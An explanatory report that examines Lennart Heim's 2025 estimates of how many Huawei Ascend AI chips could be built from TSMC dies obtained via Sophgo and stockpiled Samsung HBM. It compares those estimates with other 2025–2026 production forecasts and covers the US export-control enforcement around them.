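# Lennart Heim's estimates of Huawei Ascend production and China's AI compute gap

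## What did Heim estimate, and how did Huawei get chips made in Taiwan?

Lennart Heim, who researches the computing power behind AI, estimated in March 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei had obtained close to 3 million AI chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, despite US export controls. Heim judged that these dies and Huawei's stockpiled memory were enough for about 1.4 million Ascend 910C accelerators, Huawei's AI chips. That would equal the computing power of roughly 1 million H100 chips, which the American company Nvidia may not sell to China. In April, Heim forecast that Chinese AI models would probably match American ones within the year, while the United States would keep a large lead in total computing power.

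Heim's field is compute governance, the study of how governments can influence AI through the chips it runs on. Heim worked at GovAI, an AI policy research institute, and then at RAND, an American think tank, from January 2024 to December 2025. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* gives those dates and lists Heim among a small group of forecasters with accurate records on a public prediction platform. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* gives Heim's current title as adjunct fellow, though it still shows the RAND post. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim explained that the US controls are aimed at the chips in data centres. Chips in tanks and rockets are much simpler, closer to those in washing machines.

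Heim's figures for the Huawei dies all date from spring 2025. The full estimate came in March. On 8 April, Karen Freifeld of Reuters cited Heim for the number of dies in a story that Claims Journal also ran as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*. Heim repeated the totals on 29 April in a commentary for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and RAND republished the commentary on 2 May as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). A December 2024 thread by Heim discussed the US controls on memory only qualitatively.

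### What goes into an AI chip

A chip factory, or foundry, prints many copies of a circuit onto a round silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. AI chips need large dies. The logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures about 666 square millimetres, and only about 80 of that size fit on a standard wafer, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some dies on every wafer have defects, so a foundry's useful output depends on both the number of wafers it can process and its yield, the share of dies that work.

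Logic dies do the arithmetic, but they sit idle if data reaches them too slowly. Ordinary memory cannot supply data fast enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic dies. HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

In the last step, a packaging plant joins the logic and memory into one package, which is sold as a "chip". The 910B has one large logic die and the 910C has two. This step also ruins some chips. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs came through packaging intact in early 2025.

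A shortage at any of these stages limits how many finished chips Huawei can make. Three million logic dies are enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei cannot complete any of them without memory.

To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of the H100. By this measure, the Huawei dies together equaled about five times the largest AI cluster CSIS knew of at the time, which was the 200,000 H100s at Elon Musk's xAI in Memphis.

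The unit leaves out memory, networking and software. According to CSIS, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly tested the Ascend chips and got about 60 percent of an H100's performance from a 910C when running finished models, but found the chips unattractive for training new ones. A million H100-equivalents of Ascend chips would therefore probably do less useful work than a million H100s, especially in training.

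### Orders through Sophgo

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2019. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips made abroad with American technology, which covered TSMC because its factories use American equipment. Huawei had planned for TSMC to make a new AI accelerator that year on its 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced. The plan collapsed, and TSMC maintains that it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Further US rules in October 2022 and October 2023 aimed to stop every Chinese designer of advanced AI chips from using TSMC.

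Huawei's way back in ran through Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. Sophgo ordered Ascend logic dies from TSMC as if they were for a product of its own, and the dies went on to Huawei. This is the account that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), gave in a letter to the Commerce Department on 6 August 2026. Moolenaar dated the deliveries to 2023 and 2024 and, citing the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million. (Heim's commentary places the failure in September 2024, which fits the end of the affair better than its beginning.)

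In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles chips to see who made them, opened an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC. TSMC replied on 18 October that it obeyed the law and would act promptly if it had reason to suspect a problem, as Taipei Times (2024) reported the next day. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. That month it also told the US and Taiwanese governments that a restricted entity might have received a chip it had made for a customer, according to The Edge Singapore. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China AI chips made at 7 nanometres or finer, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the blacklist.

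A teardown can prove that TSMC's dies reached Huawei, but not how many did. Reuters's anonymous sources described the investigation and the match between the two dies, but Reuters relied on Heim for the estimate that "nearly three million chips" probably ended up with Huawei. "Chips" in that story means dies, and a reader who takes it to mean finished accelerators will overstate Huawei's supply by a factor of two or more.

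In a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the Commerce Secretary, Moolenaar repeated the figure of nearly three million and cited the Reuters story. Reuters took the figure from Heim, so the letter is not independent confirmation of his estimate.

CSIS's count is better evidence because it comes from a different source. Government officials told the think tank that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them. That is consistent with 3 million, but the total could also be well below that, and 2 million dies would make only 1 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

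Even at 2 million, the total was far larger than in ordinary chip smuggling. Heim noted in a piece for RAND that the highest estimates of smuggled chips typically ran to tens of thousands.

### The case against TSMC

US law bars TSMC from making any chips for Huawei, and from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. TSMC can defend itself under the first rule by saying that its customer deceived it. That defence is weaker under the second, because Sophgo was openly a Chinese company, and the question is whether TSMC should have recognised what kind of chip it was making. Heim thought it should have, and told Reuters that TSMC should not have made a die of this kind, which was plainly meant for AI, for a company headquartered in China. In the later commentary, Heim wrote that TSMC had lacked "basic due diligence".

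In a letter of August 2026, Moolenaar was implicitly less critical of TSMC. He explained that under the rules of the time, a Chinese company or its front could lie about a chip's specifications and final user. Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC's annual report offered "no assurance" that compliance problems would not arise.

TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, two people told Reuters in April 2025. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so if Moolenaar's valuation of $500 million is right, $1 billion is about the legal maximum. Settlements can be far smaller. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 after shipping Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives, a little over a quarter of their value. At the same ratio, TSMC would pay less than $150 million.

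As of late 2026, the case appears to be unresolved. The usual first public step is a "proposed charging letter", which sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. In April 2025, the Commerce Department had taken no public action. Moolenaar praised the department in December 2025 for holding TSMC accountable, but the only support cited was the Reuters story. By August 2026, the House Select Committee on China was again describing the $1 billion penalty as potential.

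### The foundry rule

The US government changed its rules more quickly than it dealt with the company. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip and needs an export licence. There are exceptions, such as when the chip's designer is on an approved list. Under the rule, an unknown company would no longer be able to get such chips made just by giving a plausible account of its product.

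The foundry rule was vulnerable, however, because its worldwide licence requirement came from a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that measure. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July 2026 that this had made the foundry rule ineffective and reopened the route Huawei had used, by way of front companies in places such as Singapore or Malaysia. Two other senators, Jim Banks and Andy Kim, had already asked the department to close the gap, as Nellis reported in June in *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*. Moolenaar took a milder view, saying that the legal position was ambiguous but that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and the other foundries had kept obeying the rule. On that account, the main danger was what a foundry might do later, and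 none of these letters identifies another case like Sophgo's.

New US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 give a foundry fewer ways to overcome the presumption when its customer is not an approved designer, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foundry can no longer infer a design's performance from the customer's own specifications. The rules also require licences for advanced computing items going to several more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, which addresses at least part of Warren's complaint. Three days after the rules took effect, Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported that TSMC had suspended shipments to Chinese designers, which could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars.

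### Memory bought ahead of the ban

Huawei also needed HBM for its dies and was able to get it for a long time. US controls had focused on logic chips, and Chinese firms kept acquiring massive volumes of HBM from abroad, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department announced the first countrywide restrictions on advanced HBM for China. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply with most of the package, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a US government bulletin, and an exception still allows some less advanced HBM under set conditions.

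Buyers had far more than four weeks' warning because news of the plan had leaked in the summer, in July according to Heim and in August according to CSIS. Huawei used the time to build up stock, mostly from South Korea's Samsung and possibly through shell companies.

The most detailed figures come from SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., September 2025) put China's stockpile at 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to a summary by the news site The Decoder. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement and the start of the controls. At about eight stacks each, the whole stockpile would equip about 1.6 million 910Cs. That is slightly more than the 1.4 million in Heim's estimate, so on these numbers memory would not have run out first. This assumes that Huawei could use the whole stockpile, though AI Frontiers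 attributes the 7 million stacks to "Huawei and other Chinese companies".

Estimates agree less on how long the memory would last. Heim wrote for RAND that Chinese firms had enough for "the next few years". Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough for at least a full year of its planned production. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Part of the difference must come from the assumed pace of production, because a stock that would last several years at a few hundred thousand accelerators a year would last only one year at 1.6 million.

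## How does the estimate get from dies to computing power?

Heim published the inputs and the results of the estimate but not a full model, so anyone who wants to check it has to reconstruct the steps in between. Two lines of arithmetic come close to Heim's results:

- Finished 910Cs = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8), times the packaging yield
- H100-equivalents = finished 910Cs × 0.8

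Each 910C takes two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. The packaging yield applies to both, because a failed package generally wastes its memory along with its dies. The 0.8 comes from Heim's estimate that a 910C performs about 800 trillion operations a second (800 TFLOP/s) on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, compared with roughly 990 for an H100.

Three million dies make 1.5 million packages, at two dies each, if none fail. Heim's figure was 1.4 million packages. At 800 TFLOP/s per package, that is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which Heim gave as roughly 1 million.

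Even with a full 3 million dies, enough for 1.5 million packages, 93 percent of the packages would have to work to produce 1.4 million chips. At the 75 percent that industry sources reported to CSIS, 1.4 million finished chips would require about 3.7 million dies and 15 million memory stacks, more of each than Huawei has according to published estimates. The 1.4 million figure is therefore best treated as close to the most the stockpile could produce. The table shows how the total changes with lower inputs.

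| Case | Packages before losses | Packaging yield | Finished 910Cs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million dies, no losses | 1.5 million | 100% | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Heim's result | about 1.5 million | about 93% (implied) | 1.4 million | 1.1 million |
| 3 million dies, CSIS's packaging yield | 1.5 million | 75% | 1.1 million | 0.9 million |
| CSIS's 2 million dies, no losses | 1.0 million | 100% | 1.0 million | 0.8 million |
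| CSIS's 2 million dies and packaging yield | 1.0 million | 75% | 0.75 million | 0.6 million |

The number of dies affects the estimate most. Compared with the first row, cutting the number from 3 million to 2 million lowers the estimate by 400,000 H100-equivalents, while assuming a packaging yield of 75 percent lowers it by 300,000. Replacing Heim's speed for the 910C with the lowest one that Huawei's publications imply lowers it by only about 130,000. The officials CSIS cited said "more than" 2 million dies, however, so the last two rows are low-end estimates.

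Huawei put some of the dies into single-die 910Bs rather than 910Cs. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) divides 2.9 million TSMC dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That makes 1.85 million chips, far more than Heim's 1.4 million, but hardly any more computing power, because a 910B is roughly half as powerful as a 910C. The total in H100-equivalents is therefore safer to quote than the number of chips. The split adds up to exactly 2.9 million dies, so it has no allowance for packaging losses either.

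### The memory limit

Huawei would need 11.2 million stacks of HBM to build 1.4 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues later counted 13 million stacks, which would have been enough. The 11.4 million from Samsung alone would also have been just enough, filling about 1.4 million packages. That matches Heim's result almost exactly, though this could be a coincidence, and neither count allows for packages that fail.

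The margin is thin, because Huawei would have needed 86 percent of all 13 million stacks and other Chinese chip designers wanted HBM too. In a 2026 analysis, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the foreign stockpile at more than 10 million stacks, enough for roughly 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. With only 10 million, Huawei would run out of memory after 1.25 million packages, before it ran out of dies. That would lower the total in the table's first row by about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

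Some HBM still reached China after the ban. The controls covered HBM sold on its own, but a chip that already contained HBM could still go to China if it was slow enough. According to the April article by Patel and colleagues, Samsung's distributor CoAsia Electronics shipped HBM to Faraday, a chip design company, which had it packaged beside a cheap 16-nanometre logic die. Buyers in China could then melt the solder and remove the memory. Patel and colleagues suggested that the packagers used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy. By September they believed that this trade had stopped after they exposed it, but warned that other routes might exist.

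Memory supply probably did not invalidate Heim's estimate, but Huawei had too little spare memory to build many more 910Cs, even if it had found more dies.

### Could $500 million buy 3 million dies?

Patel and colleagues valued the wafers at $500 million, which gives another possible check on the die count. At 80 dies per wafer, 3 million dies would take 37,500 wafers if every die worked, for an average price of about $13,300 per wafer.

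Some dies always fail, and TSMC's yield on the Ascend is not public. The nearest comparison is Nvidia's move to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, when about 41.5 percent of its dies were free of defects, according to CSIS. At that yield, 3 million working dies would take about 90,000 wafers, and $500 million would cover them only if TSMC charged no more than about $5,500 per wafer. For 2 million dies, the maximum price per wafer would be about $8,300 at the same yield, or $20,000 if every die worked.

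Without TSMC's actual price, these ranges overlap too much to settle the matter. If a wafer cost $10,000, to take an illustrative price, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies. Three-quarters of those dies would have to work to give Heim's total, and half to give CSIS's. Both yields are conceivable for a process that had matured for several years since Nvidia's move, though the lower one would be easier to reach.

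The $500 million valuation may have been derived from the possible $1 billion fine, in which case it is not independent evidence of the number of dies. It is exactly half the fine, as it would be if someone had worked backwards from the legal maximum, and the article that gave it came out eight days after Reuters reported the fine. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* also treated the possible fine as a clue to how much Huawei had received.

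It is also not certain which dies Heim counted. According to the Reuters story, which South China Morning Post ran as *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*, TSMC "made nearly 3 million chips" matching Sophgo's design. That could mean all the dies printed or only the working ones. If it meant all of them, a yield of about 67 percent would leave 2 million working dies, in line with CSIS's figure. This is speculation, and Patel and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, because they describe more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei received and could use in either chip.

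### Adding SMIC's dies

Huawei could also get Ascend dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. These need a term of their own:

- SMIC's working dies per month = wafers per month × share given to Ascend × dies per wafer × yield

According to CSIS, SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres in early 2025, and its yield on the Ascend was about 20 percent. The share of wafers that went to Ascend is unknown. If it was a tenth, SMIC would have made 2,000 Ascend wafers a month, holding 160,000 dies, of which 32,000 would have worked. Those dies would have been enough for 16,000 910Cs, or 12,000 after packaging losses. A year's output would have been 144,000 chips, equivalent to about 115,000 H100s, which is roughly a tenth of what Heim expected from the TSMC dies.

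Heim expected SMIC's part to be small, and the low yield largely explains why. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to have one. In the simplest model, the chance that a die has no defects is e^(−A × D), where A is its area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 20 percent on a die of 6.66 square centimetres implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. On the same production line, a die of one square centimetre, closer to the size of a phone processor, would have a yield of 79 percent. CSIS reported 50 to 70 percent for SMIC's actual phone processors, so the model's estimate is somewhat high. SMIC could therefore get far more saleable chips from a wafer by making phone processors, and Patel and colleagues give this as the reason it devoted relatively little capacity to Ascend.

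Huawei's chips for 2026, the Ascend 950 series, have two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, which thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve the yield. Under the same model, if SMIC's defect rate stayed the same, the yield on a die of that size would be about 38 percent, nearly double that of the larger die.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had reached about 40 percent, double the 20 percent used in the example. CSIS's industry sources said this was wrong, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked at reduced performance, which Huawei's customers did not much want. If the higher figure is right, SMIC's contribution in the example doubles to about 230,000 H100-equivalents a year, still well below the TSMC stockpile.

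Capacity could change the estimate much more. SMIC already had enough lithography machines, which print the circuits, but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. According to CSIS's sources, it bought them from other Chinese plants, including SiEn and Pensun, which had assured American suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips. The deal was complete by early 2025, and SMIC aimed to process 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of the year. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend, it would make 4 million dies a month, of which 800,000 would work at a 20 percent yield. That is enough for 400,000 910Cs a month before packaging losses.

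SMIC was never likely to do this. Allen, who also wrote the CSIS report, pointed out in *DeepSeek* (2025), written testimony to Congress, that Huawei needed the same process for its phones, laptops, data centres and telecoms equipment, and that SMIC had other customers. But Patel and colleagues thought the share could rise quickly, because other Chinese phone companies could still buy processors from TSMC. Huawei could therefore give up some of its own phone chips without leaving China short of phone chips.

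Patel and colleagues were much more optimistic about SMIC than Heim had been. They expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, although Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. That is nearly 2.5 million dies, almost as many as in the TSMC stockpile. At a 20 percent yield, making them would take about 13,000 wafers a month all year, when SMIC's total advanced capacity was about 20,000 a month at the start of the year and, by their own estimate, 45,000 at the end. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that Ascend got a relatively low percentage of SMIC's capacity, unless the yield was much better than CSIS believed.

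The physical evidence from spring 2025 favoured Heim. The US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910B and 910C chips, and according to Patel and colleagues, all of them contained TSMC dies. A few samples cannot establish SMIC's share, and chips bought early in the year would not reflect any later growth in that share, but this result would be surprising if SMIC had already been supplying a large part of Huawei's output.

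### How fast is a 910C?

Heim forecast that the 910C would reach about 800 TFLOP/s, with memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the memory and the logic dies) of 3.2 terabytes a second. Specifications published later came close. The first version of Huawei's technical paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gave 752 TFLOP/s and exactly 3.2 terabytes a second, from eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. In a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu announced that a system of 384 chips delivered up to 300,000 TFLOP/s, or 781 per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gave Heim's figure, up to 800.

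*AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) implies a lower number. In it, Huawei engineers describe a faster version they wrote of a routine that DeepSeek's models use to process text. Their version ran at 614 TFLOP/s, which they gave as 86.8 percent of the chip's theoretical peak, so the peak must be about 707 TFLOP/s. By the same method, their figures for the H800 imply a peak of about 990 TFLOP/s. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak arithmetic speed.

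These sources put the 910C at 71 to 81 percent of an H100, so Heim's forecast of 80 percent was good, though slightly high. Even at 71 percent, 1.4 million 910Cs would equal about 1 million H100s, the rounded total that Heim published.

In actual use, how the chips compare depends on the work. An H800 running DeepSeek's own version of the routine reached 660 TFLOP/s, only a little ahead of the 910C's 614, partly because Nvidia's chip slowed from its theoretical peak under load. But this was a single routine that Huawei's engineers had tuned for their own hardware and chosen partly because it needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. Work that moves more data is harder on the 910C.

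Heim's main caveat about the chip concerned the link between its two dies. According to the first version of *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, the link carries 270 gigabytes a second in each direction, while each die reads its own half of the memory at 1,600 gigabytes a second. A die therefore takes about six times as long to get data from the other half of the memory, and its arithmetic units may be idle while it waits.

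The link between the two dies is not much faster than the network outside the chip. Epoch AI puts each 910C's bandwidth to the other chips in its system at about 400 gigabytes a second, or 200 per die. For good performance, programmers therefore have to treat a 910C more like two neighbouring 910Bs than one large processor, and divide the work so that each die mostly uses its own memory. When a job divides cleanly, the slow link should barely reduce performance, which is probably why Liao and colleagues got so close to the theoretical peak.

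DeepSeek's reported result was that a 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance. If that is typical for running trained models, Heim's 1.4 million 910Cs would do the work of about 840,000 H100s.

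## How many Ascend chips did Huawei make?

Heim estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough parts to make 1.4 million 910Cs in total, not that it would make that many in one year. The published figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to slightly more than 800,000 Ascends.

The lowest figure came from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Colaco reported his wording as "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000".

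In September, Patel and colleagues forecast four times that number, 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024. Epoch AI estimated about 800,000. Mizuho's analyst forecast 700,000 Ascends of all types, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), and Bernstein's estimate added up to the same number. In a September story that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Bloomberg reported that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected it to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level.

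| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascends |
| Mizuho, May | 700,000 | Shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues, September | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, with dies from TSMC and SMIC |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | About 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs |
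| Bloomberg's sources, September | about 300,000 | 910Cs only |

Bloomberg's figure is closer to the other estimates than it looks, because it leaves out the 910B. Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei would use up to 1 million dies in 2025, including those in inventory. At two dies each, 300,000 910Cs would take 600,000 of them, leaving enough for 400,000 910Bs and a total of 700,000 chips. The estimates differ mainly in how many of the chips were 910Cs.

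Several of these estimates also share data. Epoch AI built its figure from other analysts' work and gave SemiAnalysis the most weight, so the closeness of 800,000 and 805,000 doesn't confirm either figure. According to The Wire China, an Nvidia report cites CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, along with Reuters on the TSMC stockpile. A number that appears in all of these sources may come from only one or two original estimates. Bloomberg's sources, the Commerce Department and the Wall Street Journal are more likely to provide separate evidence. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), the Journal had reported by June that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs, though that figure describes planned deliveries rather than finished chips.

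Some experts thought 800,000 was far too high. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used the number as a "very aggressive" assumption and called it double the highest public estimates. That comparison was wrong, because the Journal and SemiAnalysis had already published figures that high.

The output that Patel and colleagues forecast has the computing power of about 550,000 H100s, counting each 910C as a little under 0.8 of an H100 and each 910B as about a third. Epoch AI calculated 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000, and another 180,000 for 2024. The mix of chips implied by Bloomberg's sources would equal only about 370,000.

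Heim said in spring 2025 that Huawei could easily reach 1 million H100-equivalents that year. Huawei may well have had enough parts for that, but by these estimates it finished little more than half that many in 2025, and about 0.7 million over two years.

### The official 200,000

Patel and colleagues rejected the government's figure as "significantly off the mark", arguing in part that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies by early 2026 with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. Huawei's stockpile is a simpler reason to doubt the figure. Even if all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would use 400,000 dies, and Huawei had received between 2 and 3 million from TSMC. So a shortage of logic dies could not have limited Huawei to 200,000 chips, and it also had plenty of memory in early 2025.

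Kessler may have been counting something narrower. Epoch AI suggests that the figure might cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. A strict count of those would be close to zero, because Chinese companies had shipped very little HBM by then. A count of all chips with SMIC dies, regardless of where their memory was made, fits better, since a tenth of SMIC's early-2025 wafers would have been enough for about 144,000 910Cs. The phrase "production capacity" also fits new dies better than stockpiled ones.

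Officials were inconsistent, however, about which chips they were counting. A week before Kessler testified, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put China's output at about 200,000 advanced chips, of the kind used in AI training or smartphones, according to TrendForce. That figure would be too low if it included phone processors, since Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. It also matches what Huawei had told customers. According to Gulf News, the company was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. The officials may have taken their figure from Huawei's, though there is no evidence that they did.

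Heim nevertheless used the official number in an August 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, citing Lutnick's 200,000 for the year. Heim later said that Huawei was struggling, "according to reporting", to make that many. Heim argued that if Nvidia sold China a million H20s, chips designed to comply with the export controls, that would be five times what Huawei could produce. Using SemiAnalysis's figure for Huawei, a million H20s would be only about a quarter more than Huawei's production.

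Two hundred thousand 910Cs equal about 160,000 H100s in computing power, and are roughly a seventh of the 1.4 million chips Heim had thought the stockpile could yield. Both figures can be true, because the larger one is based on a stock of parts and the smaller one is a year's production. But that leaves unexplained why Huawei would finish so few chips. Heim mentioned packaging yields and a shortage of HBM, but more likely the 200,000 figure was too low.

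### Whose dies were in the chips?

Heim also thought that most of Huawei's dies came from TSMC, and the evidence for this is much better. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights opened multiple samples of the 910C and announced in October 2025 that TSMC had made the dies. The HBM was an older type from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not a newer one. If so, the samples came from the old stockpile and are not evidence of a second leak.

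There is no comparable proof of an Ascend with SMIC's dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* covered photographs of a 910B die that SMIC had "allegedly" manufactured. They showed fewer cores than the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made, but this design difference does not reveal which factory made the die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* recounted that reports had also credited SMIC with the 910B that turned out to hold TSMC's die. SemiAnalysis has since opened a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3, so SMIC can evidently make working chips on it. Huawei's 2026 Ascends use the same process, according to Epoch AI, though phone dies are far smaller than Ascend dies.

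The production estimates, like the teardowns, support Heim's claim that most of the dies came from TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei made about 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, which needed about 550,000 dies. The production it forecast for 2025 would need another 1.46 million. That makes about 2 million dies over two years, or 2.7 million if a quarter of the packages failed. The 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis attributes to TSMC would have covered all of these without SMIC. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, the minimum given by the officials CSIS cited, SMIC would have had to supply up to 700,000, or about a quarter of the total.

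It is less clear what happened to SMIC's own dies. Patel and colleagues expected nearly 2.5 million of them in 2025, but Huawei would have had little need for that many. Timing may explain this. SMIC's output rose from hundreds of thousands of dies in the first half of the year to as many as 1.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to SemiAnalysis's estimates in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. About half of the year's dies would therefore have arrived too late for most of the year's chips. If so, Huawei used the TSMC dies first, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by about the middle of 2026, and chips with SMIC's dies should appear in later teardowns.

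Heim has since used the stockpile as evidence that export controls work. When Nvidia's report highlighted it, he told The Wire China that Nvidia was in fact underscoring how well the controls were holding Huawei back. The teardowns support this for the chips of 2024 and 2025. They offer little evidence about 2026, when Huawei changed both the chip and its supplier.

### The chips of 2026

Forecasts for 2026 were even further apart. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall because Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. White House officials reportedly worked with an estimate that Huawei's capacity for 910Cs would reach "a few million". That estimate was a factor in the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, according to press reports that the House Select Committee on China cited in December 2025.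 Six months earlier, the administration had defended its export controls with a figure of 200,000. The committee doubted that China could make the 910C at scale without TSMC, "or even at all".

Epoch AI later put the year's total at 1.5 million chips by estimating how many each source of memory could support. The last column below splits that total according to the chips' published speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
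|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Remaining stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The number of chips nearly doubled from 2025, but their total computing power rose by only two-thirds. A 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, compared with four-fifths for the 910C, so counting chips overstates Huawei's growth.

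Huawei got around the HBM shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, for work that depends less on HBM. A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, and the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one piece at a time and rereads its parameters for each piece, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. The 950PR is designed for prefill and has as much memory as a 910C, 128 gigabytes, but reads it at half the speed, 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT is designed for decode and reads at 4 terabytes a second.

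Huawei describes the memory in both chips as its own. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is probably close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind that CXMT already made in volume. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM, though Epoch AI says it could also be a custom design.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for large-scale use of leading models. They did not foresee that Huawei would divide the work between two chips. They were nearly right about their main point, the shortage of HBM. Only 750,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate have HBM, slightly fewer than Huawei's total output in 2025. Chinese HBM supports 240,000 chips, just below the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range, and these are weaker than the 910Cs it assumed.

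SMIC's logic capacity does not seem to have limited production. Just over a million 950s would need about 2.7 million working dies if a fifth of the packages failed. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of the 950's size. At a yield of 38 percent, which assumes the same defect rate as the older Ascend dies, SMIC would have to process about 4,000 wafers a month, or 9 percent of the capacity of 45,000 that Patel and colleagues expected it to have by the end of 2025. Even at half that yield, SMIC would need less than a fifth of its capacity.

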